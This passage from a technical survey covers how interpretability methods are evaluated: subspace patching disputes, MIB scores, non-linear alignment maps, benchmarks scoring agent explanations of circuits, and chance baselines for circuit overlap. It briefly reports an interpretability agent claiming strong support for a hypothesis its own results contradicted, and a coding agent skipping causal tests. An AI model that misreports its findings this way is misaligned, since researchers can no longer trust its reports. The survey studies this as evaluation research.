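This calculation keeps the remaining vector at its reduced length, but the patching formula requires a vector of length 1. The rescaled patch gives an output of 5, so h3 passes, although Wu and colleagues expect rescaling to make the loss larger. The suspect direction (1, 1, 0)/√2 also passes, because the output depends on only one direction in the hidden space, and removing the disconnected part of either vector leaves that direction. The toy network therefore shows how the effect can arise but not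 whether the test detects it.

Their more general point, which doesn't depend on this calculation, is that a large disconnected part isn't enough to dismiss a subspace. Activations naturally vary along directions that later components ignore, so a direction that tracks a real variable may well have a disconnected part.

The two groups agree closely on the measurements. Wu and colleagues also found that the MLP direction flips about 4% of answers, but they interpret this as a failure to find anything. They argue that the logit measure can exaggerate small effects. If a patch lowers the probability of the right name from 0.505 to 0.5025, the logit difference falls by about half while the answer stays the same. Makelov and colleagues anticipate this objection. They note that several components often contribute to one signal, so three components that each had an effect of this size would together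 change the answer.

A second experiment, on factual recall in GPT-2 XL, is weaker evidence. Makelov and colleagues learned a separate direction for each pair of facts, for example to make the model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. Wu and colleagues object that a direction trained and tested on one pair can succeed just by making the model output the other prompt's answer, so its success is little evidence of how the model stores facts.

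The remaining disagreement is over whether the MLP contains two subspaces that both carry name position but normally cancel out, in which case the patch separates two real effects. Makelov and colleagues say they cannot rule this out, but they consider it unlikely because a similar direction should exist in almost any MLP layer that sits between two components that communicate through the residual stream. They also found a direction with a stronger effect after replacing the MLP's weights with random matrices.

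The result with random weights is evidence against the idea that training put the variable there. At a minimum, a method should not get credit for locating a variable in an MLP just because a patch there changes the output. Makelov and colleagues recommend searching in the residual stream, through which all information at a token position must pass, and checking how other components write and read the subspace. The scores for the whole component and for the direction without its disconnected part are also worth reporting.

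### One behavioural scale for different units

Most variables in trained models have no known reference subspace, so researchers cannot calculate coverage or purity. MIB's causal-variable track instead scores every kind of unit by the effect of swapping it. MIB first specifies a simple causal model of the task. A submission then pairs one of the causal model's variables with features of the language model's hidden vector. The score is interchange intervention accuracy, which is how often the two models agree after a swap.

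In one task, the model answers multiple-choice questions. The causal model first finds the position of the right option, then retrieves its letter. Suppose the first prompt has options A to D, with B correct, and the second has options W to Z, with Y correct. Copying only the position from the second prompt into the first should give C, while copying only the letter should give Y. A representation that mixes the two variables cannot pass both tests.

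Mueller and colleagues compared five ways of choosing features:

- The full vector swaps everything at one layer and token position.
- Three methods learn a mask that selects from fixed units: the vector's own coordinates, its principal components (the directions along which activations vary most) or the latents of publicly available sparse autoencoders.
- DAS learns a subspace directly.

The scores below are percentages averaged over layers, with the best layer in brackets. RAVEL is a set of questions about the attributes of cities, and the carry is the digit carried in two-digit addition.

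| Features | Option position, Gemma-2 | Option letter, Gemma-2 | Continent (RAVEL), Gemma-2 | Carry, Llama-3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAS subspace | 79 (96) | 95 (100) | 75 (84) | 52 (66) |
| Coordinates | 56 (76) | 89 (100) | 63 (65) | 52 (64) |
| Principal components | 55 (74) | 63 (79) | 63 (65) | 47 (61) |
| Latents | 48 (57) | 76 (89) | 64 (70) | 41 (60) |
| Full vector | 43 (69) | 62 (100) | 48 (64) | 35 (46) |

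The full vector shows the behavioural drawback of low purity. It contains every variable present at that point, so swapping it changes all of them together. It can still score 100% for the option letter at the best layer, which means a high score at one layer does not prove that a method has isolated a variable.

DAS had the highest or joint highest average in nearly every comparison, partly because it can build new directions to maximise the score, while the masks can only choose among existing ones. Latents generally did no better than ordinary coordinates, which is a poor result for dictionaries meant to provide better units. No method gave good evidence of a carry variable. The models may not use one, or they may encode it in a form that these methods cannot find.

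The track also scored four heads from the published IOI circuit, using squared error between the causal model's logit difference and GPT-2 small's, so lower is better. Assigning whole heads to each variable gave errors of 2.26 for the repeated name's position and 2.67 for its identity. DAS subspaces within the heads reduced these to 1.93 and 2.19. Whole heads therefore separate the two variables to some extent, but subspaces separate them better.

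Several later papers use these tasks:

- *PLOT* (2026) tested a cheaper search on the multiple-choice task, limiting its direct interventions to 1,152 dimensions, half the width of the residual stream. Its best version without DAS scored 86.1%, against 85.7% for masked principal components and 75.6% for masked latents. Using the search to narrow down where DAS looks gave 87.5% and was about 20 times faster than full DAS, which remained the most accurate.
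- *From Directions to Regions* (2026) learned features from the local geometry of activations, without using the causal model, and then selected among them with a mask. On the validation data for multiple choice and RAVEL, these features consistently beat the other unsupervised ones and were often competitive with supervised methods.
- *Programmable Semantic Interventions* (2026) gave its subspaces the same number of dimensions as those of DAS and included random subspaces of equal size as a floor. Most of its results come from a single run. Three runs at one site differed by about 0.9 points either way.

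Size limits matter because a subspace can cover much of the reference just by being large. A random subspace with half of the available dimensions has an expected coverage of 0.5 for any reference in the same space. *Programmable Semantic Interventions* matches the number of dimensions, which makes it easier to attribute a difference in score to the choice of directions.

*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports the results of an open competition based on MIB. The leaderboard remains open. In the causal-variable track, one team submitted two methods and made significant gains using low-dimensional and non-linear projections. The gain from non-linear projections is harder to interpret, because a more flexible map can also fit variables that the model does not use.

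### When an alignment map can fit anything

DAS rotates the activation vector and assigns some of the rotated coordinates to a variable. Causal abstraction also permits non-linear maps, as long as they are reversible. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that with no limit on these maps, any algorithm for a task fits any network that solves it, under five assumptions:

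1. The possible inputs are countable, as text strings are.
2. Different inputs produce different activations at every layer.
3. At every layer, some activation can produce each possible output.
4. The network has enough neurons, in a suitable order, to hold the algorithm's variables.
5. The network solves the task.

The second assumption means that a hidden vector identifies its input, so a sufficiently complex map can compute any variable the algorithm would compute from that input. The third means that after a swap, the map can send the result to an activation that produces the required answer. The map can therefore carry out the algorithm's computation itself. This is a stronger form of the problem with merges that discard causally relevant differences, because the behavioural test passes even when the network never computed the variable.

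The theorem proves that such a map exists, but it doesn't guarantee that training will find it. Sutter and colleagues therefore trained maps of increasing complexity. In a small network trained to detect whether two pairs of inputs are both equal or both unequal, linear maps did much worse at the third layer than at earlier ones. Non-linear maps scored almost perfectly at every layer, which removed the apparent evidence about where the network computes each equality. The most complex map still scored above 80% on an untrained version of the network.

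They then tested an IOI algorithm on Pythia models with 31 to 410 million parameters. Non-linear maps fitted it perfectly to randomly initialised models of every size. The maps also fitted it to trained models too small to do the task, so the fifth assumption is not necessary in practice. The largest model began to learn IOI around training step 3,000, but an eight-layer map scored almost perfectly from the start. The linear map's score followed the model's accuracy much more closely.

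Some fits failed. An algorithm that copies the first input stayed at about 50% with all three kinds of map, probably because the non-linear map was too small. More importantly, the IOI map failed on test prompts with names that did not appear in training. A held-out set that used the training names had not revealed this problem.

The simplest restriction that can make a high score informative again is to allow only linear maps, which is reasonable if there is independent evidence that the model encodes the variable linearly. Sutter and colleagues recommend this case by case. They also note that linear maps sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy, so even a linear map may learn part of the task. Without such evidence, researchers can report how the score changes with the complexity of the map. They can also test on new names and templates, and fit the same kind of map to a randomly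 initialised model. If the untrained model scores as well as the trained one, the score is not evidence that training produced the variable.

Requiring the method to be linear is not enough. A linear method found the disputed direction in GPT-2's MLP, and the direction generalised when Makelov and colleagues tested it on names, objects and sentence templates absent from training. Only patching the whole layer and removing the disconnected part gave reason to doubt it.

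## Credit for the right component with the wrong role

A method can find the right head or subspace and still describe it wrongly. Conmy and colleagues treat finding a circuit and explaining its parts as separate tasks, and ACDC does only the first. They report that ACDC found all five component types in the later-year circuit, but those types came from an earlier analysis done by hand. Newer systems also explain the components, using language models. Researchers therefore have to decide how much credit a correctly located component deserves when its role in the circuit is described wrongly.

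### Location, role and connections

A researcher who adds a component to a circuit diagram usually claims three things: where the component is, what it does and what it connects to. Any one of these claims can be wrong while the others are right. In the invented example, any-member merging counts H1, H2, H3 and H5 as recovered. Suppose the method correctly labels H1 and H2 as locating a word, but labels H3 as a copier when H3 suppresses a rival answer. Suppose also that the reference has connections from H1 to H3, H2 to H3 and H3 to H4, and that the method reports only the first two.

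| Score | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Location recall | 3 of 4 reference heads found | 0.75 |
| Role accuracy on located reference heads | 2 of 3 described correctly | 0.67 |
| Joint recall | 2 of 4 reference heads found and described correctly | 0.50 |
| Connection recall | 2 of 3 connections reported | 0.67 |

Reporting these scores separately gives the most information but may not settle which of two methods is better. One way to combine them is to multiply location recall by role accuracy, which gives 0.75 × 0.67 ≈ 0.5. The product equals joint recall because role accuracy here covers only the heads that the method found.

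Multiplying role accuracy by location recall can mislead when role accuracy comes from a separate test. Suppose a method finds three of the four heads in a reference circuit, and an explainer given all four describes three correctly. The product is 0.56. If the explainer described only the heads that the method found, joint recall would be 0.5 or 0.75, depending on which head it gets wrong.

A researcher can also give some credit for location alone:

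score = (1/|R|) Σ [λ + (1 − λ) r(u)], summed over the reference units u that the method found

Here r(u) is the role score of unit u, from 0 to 1, and λ is the credit for finding the unit. Setting λ to 1 gives location recall, and setting it to 0 gives joint recall. With λ = 0.5, the example scores 0.625. A high λ suits someone deciding where to look next, and a low λ suits someone who plans to rely on the description.

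### AgenticInterpBench

Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, introduced AgenticInterpBench, a benchmark that gives an agent the correct circuit and scores only its explanation. It uses 84 of the 86 models in InterpBench. Khan and colleagues left out the two IOI models because language models may already know the published IOI circuit. Each of the other models follows a known program, so they could trace every component back to the variable it computes. They gave each of the 163 components a short note on its role and one of five tags:

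| Tag | What the component does | Type | Number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mapper | Transforms the value at each position separately | MLP | 72 |
| Combiner | Combines two or more signals into one | MLP | 33 |
| Indicator | Detects a property of the current token and outputs a yes-or-no signal | MLP | 15 |
| Aggregator | Summarises several positions, for example by counting | Head | 32 |
| Router | Moves content from one position to another | Head | 11 |

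A tag is either right or wrong. Two language models, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, score each note 0 (wrong), 1 (partly correct) or 2 (correct). Khan and colleagues keep the lower score because they consider giving too much credit to a wrong claim about a mechanism more harmful than giving too little to an incomplete one. They then rescale the scores to between 0 and 1.

One of their examples of a partly correct note describes the attention head in frac_prevs. The agent correctly said that the head uses earlier positions to compute the fraction of tokens that are "x", but added that it attends mostly to the positions with an "x". The head actually attends equally to all positions so far. For the tokens "c", "x", "a", the markers for "x" are 0, 1 and 0, and their average is the right answer, 1/3. A head that attended only to the "x" would output 1, so the mistaken detail would make the mechanism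 fail.

The agent in these tests, HyVE, studies one component at a time. It observes the component's activations or attention, proposes a role, and tests the proposal by intervening on the component. If the test fails, it tries again, with up to three proposals per component. It sees the list of tags only after this process, then assigns a tag to each component and infers the task that the whole circuit performs. Khan and colleagues ran HyVE with four language models:

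| Model | Tag accuracy | Description quality | Task accuracy | Code that ran without error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.74 | 0.46 | 0.63 | 0.52 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.79 | 0.58 | 0.75 | 0.93 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.76 | 0.59 | 0.83 | 0.80 |
| Qwen-3-Coder-30B | 0.67 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.62 |

Always guessing "mapper" would give a tag accuracy of 72/163, or 0.44. But the agent also knows whether each component is a head or an MLP, and no tag applies to both types. Guessing "mapper" for every MLP and "aggregator" for every head would give 104/163, or 0.64, so Qwen's 0.67 is hardly evidence that it understood the components. Description quality separates the models much better. Qwen's tag accuracy is 0.12 below Claude's, while its description quality is less than half of Claude's.

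An average description score of 0.5 could mean that every note was partly correct, or that half were correct and half wrong. This difference matters to anyone using the notes, so it would help to report how many were correct, partly correct and wrong.

Taking the lower of the two judges' scores has a modest effect. Using GPT-5.4's judgments alone would have raised the description scores by 0.01 to 0.03, while using Gemini's alone would have raised them by up to 0.12. The judges disagree on whether Claude or Gemini wrote the better descriptions, so the 0.01 difference between those two models' scores means little. Human ratings of 68 descriptions support the scoring. With the lower score taken on both sides, the human and model judges had a Cohen's kappa of 0.76, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

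The benchmark hardly tests connections between components. HyVE writes an account of how information flows between them, but the benchmark does not score it. The circuits also average fewer than two components, so there is often little to connect.

Khan and colleagues also tried HyVE on a circuit of ten components that Llama-3-8B uses to add three numbers. They worked out the reference roles themselves through interventions, and deliberately kept four components with weak causal effects to see whether the agents would be misled. Human raters judged the descriptions:

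| Model | Correct | Partly correct | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 8 | 2 | 0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 6 | 3 | 1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1 | 2 | 7 |

Gemini had the highest description score on the small models but the lowest here, mainly because it mistook signals that only correlate with the answer for causes. Ten components are too few for a reliable ranking, but the reversal suggests that scores on constructed models may not carry over to trained ones. One of the ten, head 1 in layer 16, is a backup. Removing it alone does not reduce accuracy, but removing it together with two other heads does. Claude first described it as a main route for the third number, then corrected this after its test showed no effect.

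### Comparing agents with published explanations

Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, compared an agent's explanations of six circuits with published analyses in which researchers had grouped the components by role.

| Circuit | Model | Components | Groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | GPT-2 small | 18 heads | 6 |
| IOI | Pythia-160M | 14 heads | 7 |
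| Later year | GPT-2 small | 8 heads, 4 MLPs | 2 |
| Last letter of an acronym | GPT-2 small | 8 heads | 3 |
| Colour of a listed object | GPT-2 medium | 27 heads | 3 |
| Which object is in a box (entity tracking) | LLaMA-7B | 64 heads | 4 |

Their agent uses Claude Opus 4.1 and receives the correct list of components. For each one, it designs experiments with attention patterns, activation patching and the logit lens, which converts a component's output directly into next-token predictions. Claude then groups the components by their descriptions. In a one-shot system used for comparison, Claude receives a fixed set of experimental results and writes an explanation in a single step.

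Haklay and colleagues measured three kinds of accuracy:

- Component functionality accuracy is the share of components whose description GPT-5 matches to the published description of the right group.
- Cluster functionality accuracy uses the agent's description of each group instead. It takes the share of the group's components that this description places correctly, then averages over groups.
- Component assignment accuracy ignores the descriptions. The Hungarian algorithm pairs the agent's groups with the published ones so that as many components as possible land in matching groups, and the score is the share that do.

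In the invented example, the reference groups are {H1, H2}, {H3} and {H4}. If an agent returned {H1}, {H2, H3} and {H4}, the best pairing would match {H1} with {H1, H2} and {H2, H3} with {H3}. Only H2 would be misplaced, so the assignment accuracy would be 0.75. An agent that grouped the heads perfectly but swapped the descriptions of copying and suppression would still score 1.0, so assignment accuracy should be reported with one of the other scores.

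Over 15 groupings per circuit, both systems often agreed with the published explanations but rarely matched them perfectly. The agent made 6,382 tool calls in total but did about as well as the one-shot system.

The matching procedure can also give full marks to an explanation that is partly wrong, because GPT-5 picks whichever published description is closest. The later-year circuit has only two descriptions to choose from, one for a group containing all the heads and one for a group containing all the MLPs, so agreement there is weak evidence that the agent understood what the components do.

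### How well components fit their published roles

An agent that disagrees with a published role is not always wrong. In the published analysis of IOI in Pythia-160M, head 2.6 (head 6 in layer 2) is labeled a previous token head, but the agent's experiments did not consistently support this. Haklay and colleagues then checked the head on 150 passages of general text and found that the previous token received the most attention in only 42% of cases. This is good evidence against calling it a previous token head in general, but weaker evidence against the original label, which was about IOI prompts.

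Haklay and colleagues found a similar problem in entity tracking, where the published analysis describes 40 heads as value fetchers, which attend to the object in the queried box and copy it to the output. Only 12 of the 40 attended most strongly to the correct object on more than half of the 500 prompts tested. The share of prompts ranged from 2% for head 14.13 to 90% for head 15.5. When they read the output of head 24.5 through the logit lens, the top prediction was a wrong object in 66% of cases. These heads may well help as a group, but "value fetcher" describes some of them poorly.

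A yes-or-no label depends on the threshold researchers choose. *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (2026) classifies heads using a selectivity score, which measures how specialised each head is in attending to the previous token. In Pythia 1B, 13 heads qualify as previous token heads at a threshold of 50, and eight qualify at a threshold of 100. An agent that gave this label to one of the five heads that qualify only at the lower threshold would be right at 50 and wrong at 100.

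A replication by Adam Scherlis in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) offers a graded alternative. Scherlis replaced a head's attention pattern in small two-layer models with an idealised version of its supposed role. The role's score is then the share of the head's effect on the loss (the model's prediction error) that the idealised version preserves:

recovered share = (loss without the head − loss with the idealised head) / (loss without the head − original loss)

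Replacing the previous token head's attention pattern with exact attention to the previous token recovered 99%. Induction heads attend to the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the current token. A simple version of this rule recovered about 65%, and also allowing matches on the last two tokens added another 10 percentage points. The simple rule is therefore a partly correct description, and the score measures how much it leaves out. This test replaces only a head's attention pattern, so it would not detect a mistake about what the head writes.

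### Recall, guessing and missing experiments

A correct explanation may come from what the model already knew rather than from the experiments. When Haklay and colleagues asked Claude, without tools, what it knew about the IOI circuit, Claude gave the published role for 16 of the 18 heads in the answer they printed. GPT-5, their judge, also recalled parts of the circuit but mislabeled two duplicate token heads as previous token heads.

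This was hard to detect from the explanations. Claude did not mention recognising the task and usually avoided the published terms, although the one-shot system once used "name mover". Both systems also made mistakes despite knowing the answer. For entity tracking, Claude did not recognise the circuit but guessed a similar algorithm from the task alone.

To see how much the systems relied on evidence, Haklay and colleagues mixed the results of each experiment with a scrambled copy:

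(1 − α) × (original result) + α × (scrambled result)

On IOI, accuracy changed little at low levels of noise but fell substantially when α was above 0.7, so recall alone can't explain the results. The stability at lower levels is ambiguous, since the systems may have relied on memory or detected the original pattern despite the noise.

Scores for the final explanation also don't measure how the agent reached it. Khan and colleagues compared HyVE with Claude Code, a general coding agent that used the same underlying model without HyVE's fixed steps. Both identified the task with an accuracy of 0.767 on 31 circuits, but Claude Code carried out a causal intervention on only 15 of them. On 12 it only observed the model being studied, and on four it inferred the task from example inputs and outputs without loading that model.

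When Khan and colleagues removed HyVE's testing step, description quality fell by 0.06 to 0.07 for Claude and Gemini but by only 0.01 for GPT-5.4 and Qwen. A good description score is therefore weak evidence that the agent tested its claim.

In *The Story is Not the Science* (2026), an evaluator compares an agent's conclusions with the results of the code it ran. In one IOI example, the agent wrote that its circuit strongly supported the hypothesis, but its results showed a performance retention of −4.2%, which the evaluator judged worse than random. A comparison with published roles could miss this contradiction if the agent had recalled the right labels.

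### Swapping heads instead of comparing descriptions

Haklay and colleagues propose a test that needs no published explanation. If two heads have the same role, swapping their weights should hardly change the model's behaviour. They swap the weights that determine where each head looks (query and key), and separately those that determine what it writes (value and output). The distance between two heads is

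dist(h1, h2) = ½ (√JSD_QK + √JSD_OV)

where JSD, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, measures how much each swap changes the model's next-token probabilities. Zero means no change.

They then calculate a silhouette score for each grouping. If a is a head's average distance to the others in its group, and b is its average distance to the nearest other group, the head's score is (b − a) / max(a, b). The average over heads is close to 1 when the groups are tight and well separated, and negative when heads tend to be closer to another group than to their own.

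| Circuit | Random groups | Published groups | Agent, average (best) | One-shot, average (best) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI, GPT-2 small | −0.28 | 0.21 | 0.03 (0.12) | −0.08 (0.21) |
| IOI, Pythia-160M | −0.24 | 0.10 | 0.07 (0.15) | 0.00 (0.09) |
| Acronyms | −0.18 | 0.16 | −0.02 (0.30) | 0.00 (0.30) |
| Object colours | −0.28 | 0.02 | 0.01 (0.05) | 0.02 (0.06) |
| Entity tracking | −0.24 | 0.17 | −0.13 (−0.09) | −0.09 (−0.08) |

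The published groups beat random ones on all five circuits, which suggests that the distance is related to role. On four circuits, the agents' groupings also tended to score higher when they agreed better with the published groups, but on Pythia-160M the correlation was close to zero. However, the published groups for object colours score only 0.02, and the best groupings of the acronym heads score almost twice as high as the published one. It is unclear from these scores whether the published groups are wrong or the distance is a poor measure of role.

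The distance may also be too strict. Two heads in different layers can do the same job but read from and write to different directions in the residual stream, so that swapping their weights would break both. For example, the duplicate token heads in GPT-2 small are in layers 0 and 3.

A more basic limit is that the test doesn't score the descriptions. It checks whether an agent has grouped similar heads together, so correct groups with entirely wrong descriptions would get a full score. Haklay and colleagues present the test as a proof of concept that addresses only some of the problems they identified.

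### Components that need more than one label

Some scoring rules assume that each component has one role. This assumption fails for Python docstring completion, one of the tasks that Conmy and colleagues used to test ACDC. The prompt contains a function's arguments and a docstring that describes the first few, and a small model should name the next one. Head 1.4 does two jobs in the model's circuit for this task, at different token positions. A method that describes only one of these jobs is correct but incomplete. Splitting the head by position and scoring each job separately would give the method a role recall of 0.5 and a precision of 1.0.

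Entity tracking has similar cases. The published groups have 64 entries but only 61 distinct heads, because head 11.23 appears in three groups and head 12.23 in two. Haklay and colleagues group components separately at each token position, so a head can have several roles if it performs them at different positions.

Roles also depend on the task. In GPT-2 small, heads 5.5 and 6.9 are induction heads in the IOI circuit, but in the later-year circuit they identify the starting year. Both labels may describe the same behaviour, in which a head attends to an earlier token and passes on information about it. An agent that gave this more general description would probably lose marks against both reference circuits.

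Negative name mover heads are a harder case for partial credit. In GPT-2 small's IOI circuit, heads 10.7 and 11.10 attend to names much as the name movers do, but they lower the logits of those names instead of raising them. Suppose an agent calls one of them a name mover. A scheme with equal marks for where a head attends, what information it uses and which way it pushes the output would give this description two thirds of the marks. But the description implies that removing the head would lower the logit of the right name, when it should raise it. It would be safer to give no role credit when the direction is wrong.

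Even the direction of a head's effect needs a careful definition. In Pythia-160M, heads 8.9 and 9.5 both reduce the model's confidence in names that have appeared earlier. Head 8.9 mostly reduces confidence in the wrong name, which helps with the task, while head 9.5 reduces confidence in the right one, which hurts. Since the two heads have the same mechanism but opposite effects on the answer, a description of either should state both its mechanism and its effect.

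### Two broad roles for every task

Zheng, He and colleagues (2027), in *S3martCirc*, avoid detailed labels by using two roles that apply to any task. Passthrough nodes move information with little change, and functional nodes transform it. S3martCirc decides between them by comparing how similar the token positions are to one another before and after the node:

FI = ‖Sim(X) − Sim(Y)‖ / ‖Sim(X)‖

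X is the node's input, Y is its output, and Sim is a table of the cosine similarities between every pair of positions. The training objective favours the functional label when this score is above 1 and the passthrough label when it is below. The score is less informative for single neurons, which S3martCirc also classifies, because a neuron outputs one number per position and any two nonzero outputs therefore have a cosine of 1 or −1.

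On the acronym task in GPT-2, S3martCirc recovered four of the eight heads in the published circuit, for a location recall of 0.5. It classified head 1.0, a previous token head, as passthrough, and head 11.4, which copies the right letter to the output, as functional. Both labels match Zheng and colleagues' translation of the published roles into their own categories. It labelled head 8.11 passthrough and head 10.10 functional, although earlier work found that each head can either pass information along or copy the letter, depending on the intervention.

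Zheng and colleagues explain that the human analysis tested what each head can do under isolated interventions, while S3martCirc measures what it mostly does across many prompts. This explanation is plausible, but it means either label would count as correct for the two disputed heads, so only heads 1.0 and 11.4 can be used to check the labels. The list that Haklay and colleagues use puts both disputed heads among the letter movers, which are functional nodes in S3martCirc's terms. By that list, the label for head 8.11 is wrong, role accuracy is 0.75, and joint recall is 0.375 instead of 0.5.

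The two roles also miss distinctions that matter for IOI. Name movers and negative name movers are both functional, so a method that confused them would lose no credit. Name movers are also an odd fit for this category, since Wang and colleagues describe them as copying a name. The closest tag in AgenticInterpBench would be "router", meaning a component that moves content from one position to another. An agent could therefore describe a name mover as moving information and be right under one scheme and wrong under the other.

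## Whether agreement at a coarse level beats chance

When there are only two broad roles, a method will often assign the right one by chance. Coarse units also make chance agreement more likely. A model has far fewer heads than latents, so even a random list of latents will include some from many of the reference heads.

### Ten random latents

Suppose someone draws ten of the 1,200 latents in the invented example at random. Each head has 100 latents, so the chance that a given head contains none of the ten is

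(1100/1200) × (1099/1199) × … × (1091/1191) ≈ 0.42

Each head therefore has a 58% chance of containing at least one drawn latent, so the draw includes latents from 12 × 0.58 ≈ 7 heads on average. Under any-member merging, where one latent is enough to count its head, expected recall is 0.58. Expected precision is 0.33, because these heads are selected at random and four of the 12 are in the reference.

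The method's recall of 0.75 looks less impressive given that random draws of ten latents do at least as well 43% of the time. Chance agreement is even higher for longer lists, with 30 random latents, 2.5% of the total, having an expected recall of 0.93.

A general correction is

corrected score = (S − E) / (S_max − E)

where S is the observed score, E is the average score of random circuits and S_max is the highest possible score, usually 1. A corrected score of 0 means chance level and 1 means the best possible result. Cohen's kappa corrects agreement between judges in the same way.

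Correcting for chance lowers recall in the example from 0.75 to 0.40 and precision from 0.75 to 0.63. If a head needs at least two latents to count, raw recall is 0.5, but chance recall also drops, to 0.20, so corrected recall is 0.38. The two merge rules therefore disagree much less on recall after correction.

A chance-corrected score doesn't show whether the excess over chance could be luck, so researchers should also report how often random circuits score at least as high. When this probability is hard to calculate, they can estimate it by generating a few thousand random circuits and scoring each one by the same rule.

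### What the baseline should hold fixed

Random circuits should resemble the recovered one in every respect that the method shouldn't get credit for. The most obvious is size, which can be measured in latents or in heads. The method's ten latents fall in only four heads, with six of the latents in H1. Four random heads have an expected recall of 0.33, compared with 0.58 for ten random latents.

Layer matters too. Suppose H1 to H6 are in the first layer and H7 to H12 are in the second. All of the method's latents and the whole reference are in the first layer.

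| What the random circuits keep fixed | Expected recall | Share with recall of at least 0.75 |
|---|---|---|
| Four heads | 0.33 | 7% |
| Ten latents | 0.58 | 43% |
| Ten latents, all from the first layer | 0.84 | 91% |

The method does worse than chance against the layer-matched baseline. It found the right layer, but its recall is no evidence that it could tell the heads in that layer apart. The layer-matched baseline gives no credit for finding the layer, so a researcher who considers that an achievement can report both baselines.

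Third, the random circuits should have the same number of heads and the same number of MLPs as the recovered circuit. Some search methods strongly favour MLPs, and a model has few of them, so two circuits made mostly of MLPs will overlap whatever the task.

### Two models that learned the same proofs

A baseline can still miss an artefact of the comparison itself. Sheng and Fu (2026), in *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, found one in models that predict the first step of a proof in Lean, a language for computer-checkable proofs. Each prompt lists some facts and a goal. For example, if the facts are h_p and h_q, the goal "p and q" requires the step "exact And.intro h_p h_q". Four atomic tasks need one rule each, and five compositional tasks combine rules, as in "(p and q) or r". The names, the order of the facts and the irrelevant facts vary at random, while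 the rules stay the same.

The main model has eight layers of 128 heads and about 416 million parameters. Sheng and Fu compared a dense version with one in which 75% of the weights are zero, both after supervised training and reinforcement learning. They extracted three kinds of graph:

- The core circuit is a compact set of components that preserves the model's answer.
- The extended support graph also keeps the surrounding parts that read, write and route information.
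- The fixed-loss pruning graph is the smallest circuit they tested that keeps the prediction error within a set budget.

They then compared the two models' graphs at two levels. At the finer level, they grouped connections by layer, the type of component at each end, and whether those components also belonged to the atomic circuits. They then calculated the Jaccard index between the ten highest-scoring groups from each model. At the coarser level, they counted the selected connections passing through each head and compared the ten heads with the highest counts. One split used prompts that both models answered correctly, and the other used near misses. Each split had 16 comparisons, matched by task and kind of graph.

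| Comparison | Successes | Near misses |
|---|---|---|
| Heads, ties broken by a fixed order | 0.666 | 0.554 |
| Heads, ties broken at random | 0.028 | 0.027 |
| Connection groups | 0.163 | 0.142 |
| Score-weighted baseline for connection groups | 0.155 | 0.137 |

### How ties produced the overlap between heads

A Jaccard index of 0.666 corresponds to sharing eight heads out of ten. But many heads had equal counts, and the code broke ties by the order in which it listed the heads. Suppose the same 100 heads tie for first place in both models. A fixed order picks the same ten heads each time, giving an index of 1, whereas separate random picks for each model would share about one head, giving an index of roughly 0.05.

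An ordinary random baseline did not reveal the problem with breaking ties in a fixed order. Sheng and Fu drew random sets of heads and found an average overlap of 0.199 for successes and 0.185 for near misses, so the observed overlap seemed highly significant (p < 0.001). But they drew these sets only from the 31 to 33 heads, out of 1,024 in the model, that had already made some top-ten list, and the fixed order had helped choose those heads. A second baseline, which accounted for differences in the heads' numbers of connections, gave 0.250 and 0.225 and did not reveal the problem either. Researchers therefore need to test tie-breaking separately by repeating the selection with ties broken at random.

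The July abstract of *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared* described the set of selected heads as stable. The October version withdraws that claim and reports that the overlap falls sharply when ties are broken at random.

Connection counts still carry some information about which heads matter. In a separate pair of models, Sheng and Fu ablated every head in turn and listed the 100 with the largest effects on each task. Over nine tasks, these lists included 31 of the 90 heads selected by count in the dense model and 46 of 90 in the sparse one, compared with about nine expected by chance. However, this baseline does not account for the selected heads being concentrated in certain layers.

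The same pair of models allowed a comparison without ties. Sheng and Fu estimated the effect of individual weights, then added up the estimates for each head. The top-ten lists of heads had an average Jaccard index of 0.00585, equivalent to one shared head over all nine tasks. Random heads would give 0.00534. The weight scores did pick out important weights, since removing the 10,000 highest-ranked ones raised the loss more than removing random ones in 16 of 18 cases.

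This near-zero overlap doesn't prove that the models solve the tasks differently, because heads are numbered arbitrarily within a layer. Head 3 in one model could do what head 9 does in the other, and the comparison would count this as a mismatch. Overlap by head number is much easier to interpret when both circuits come from the same model.

### Connection groups against two baselines

Connection groups do not depend on head numbers, but their overlap was also close to chance. Whether it was significantly above chance depends on how chance is defined. If every group is equally likely to be drawn into the random sets, the expected overlap for successes is 0.126, and the observed 0.163 is significantly higher (p = 0.04). If groups with higher scores are more likely to be drawn, the expected overlap is 0.155, and the difference is not significant (p = 0.32). The weighted baseline is stricter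 because it accounts for groups that score highly in both models, but a researcher might want to count those shared high scores as part of the agreement.

Dense models overlapped more clearly with models at other levels of sparsity. The last column shows Sheng and Fu's figures for successes after applying the correction given earlier.

| Share of weights set to zero | Observed overlap | Score-weighted baseline | Corrected overlap |
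|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.287 | 0.215 | 0.09 |
| 50% | 0.326 | 0.186 | 0.17 |
| 75% | 0.163 | 0.155 | 0.01 |
| 90% | 0.167 | 0.109 | 0.07 |

The raw figures for 75% and 90% are almost the same, yet only the second is clearly above its baseline.

A high raw overlap can also be close to chance. When Sheng and Fu extracted circuits twice from the same model, the connection groups had an overlap of 0.78 to 0.80. This was 0.17 to 0.18 above the baseline in the dense model, but in the sparse model the baseline was already 0.75 to 0.77, probably because there were few groups to choose from. The order of the groups was more informative in the sparse model, since the two rankings agreed much better than random ones. Model depth had a similar effect in a comparison made before reinforcement learning, where overlap was about 0.40 in four-layer models and 0.14 to 0.15 in eight-layer ones, but both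 figures were close to their baselines.

### Joint and separate query and key nodes

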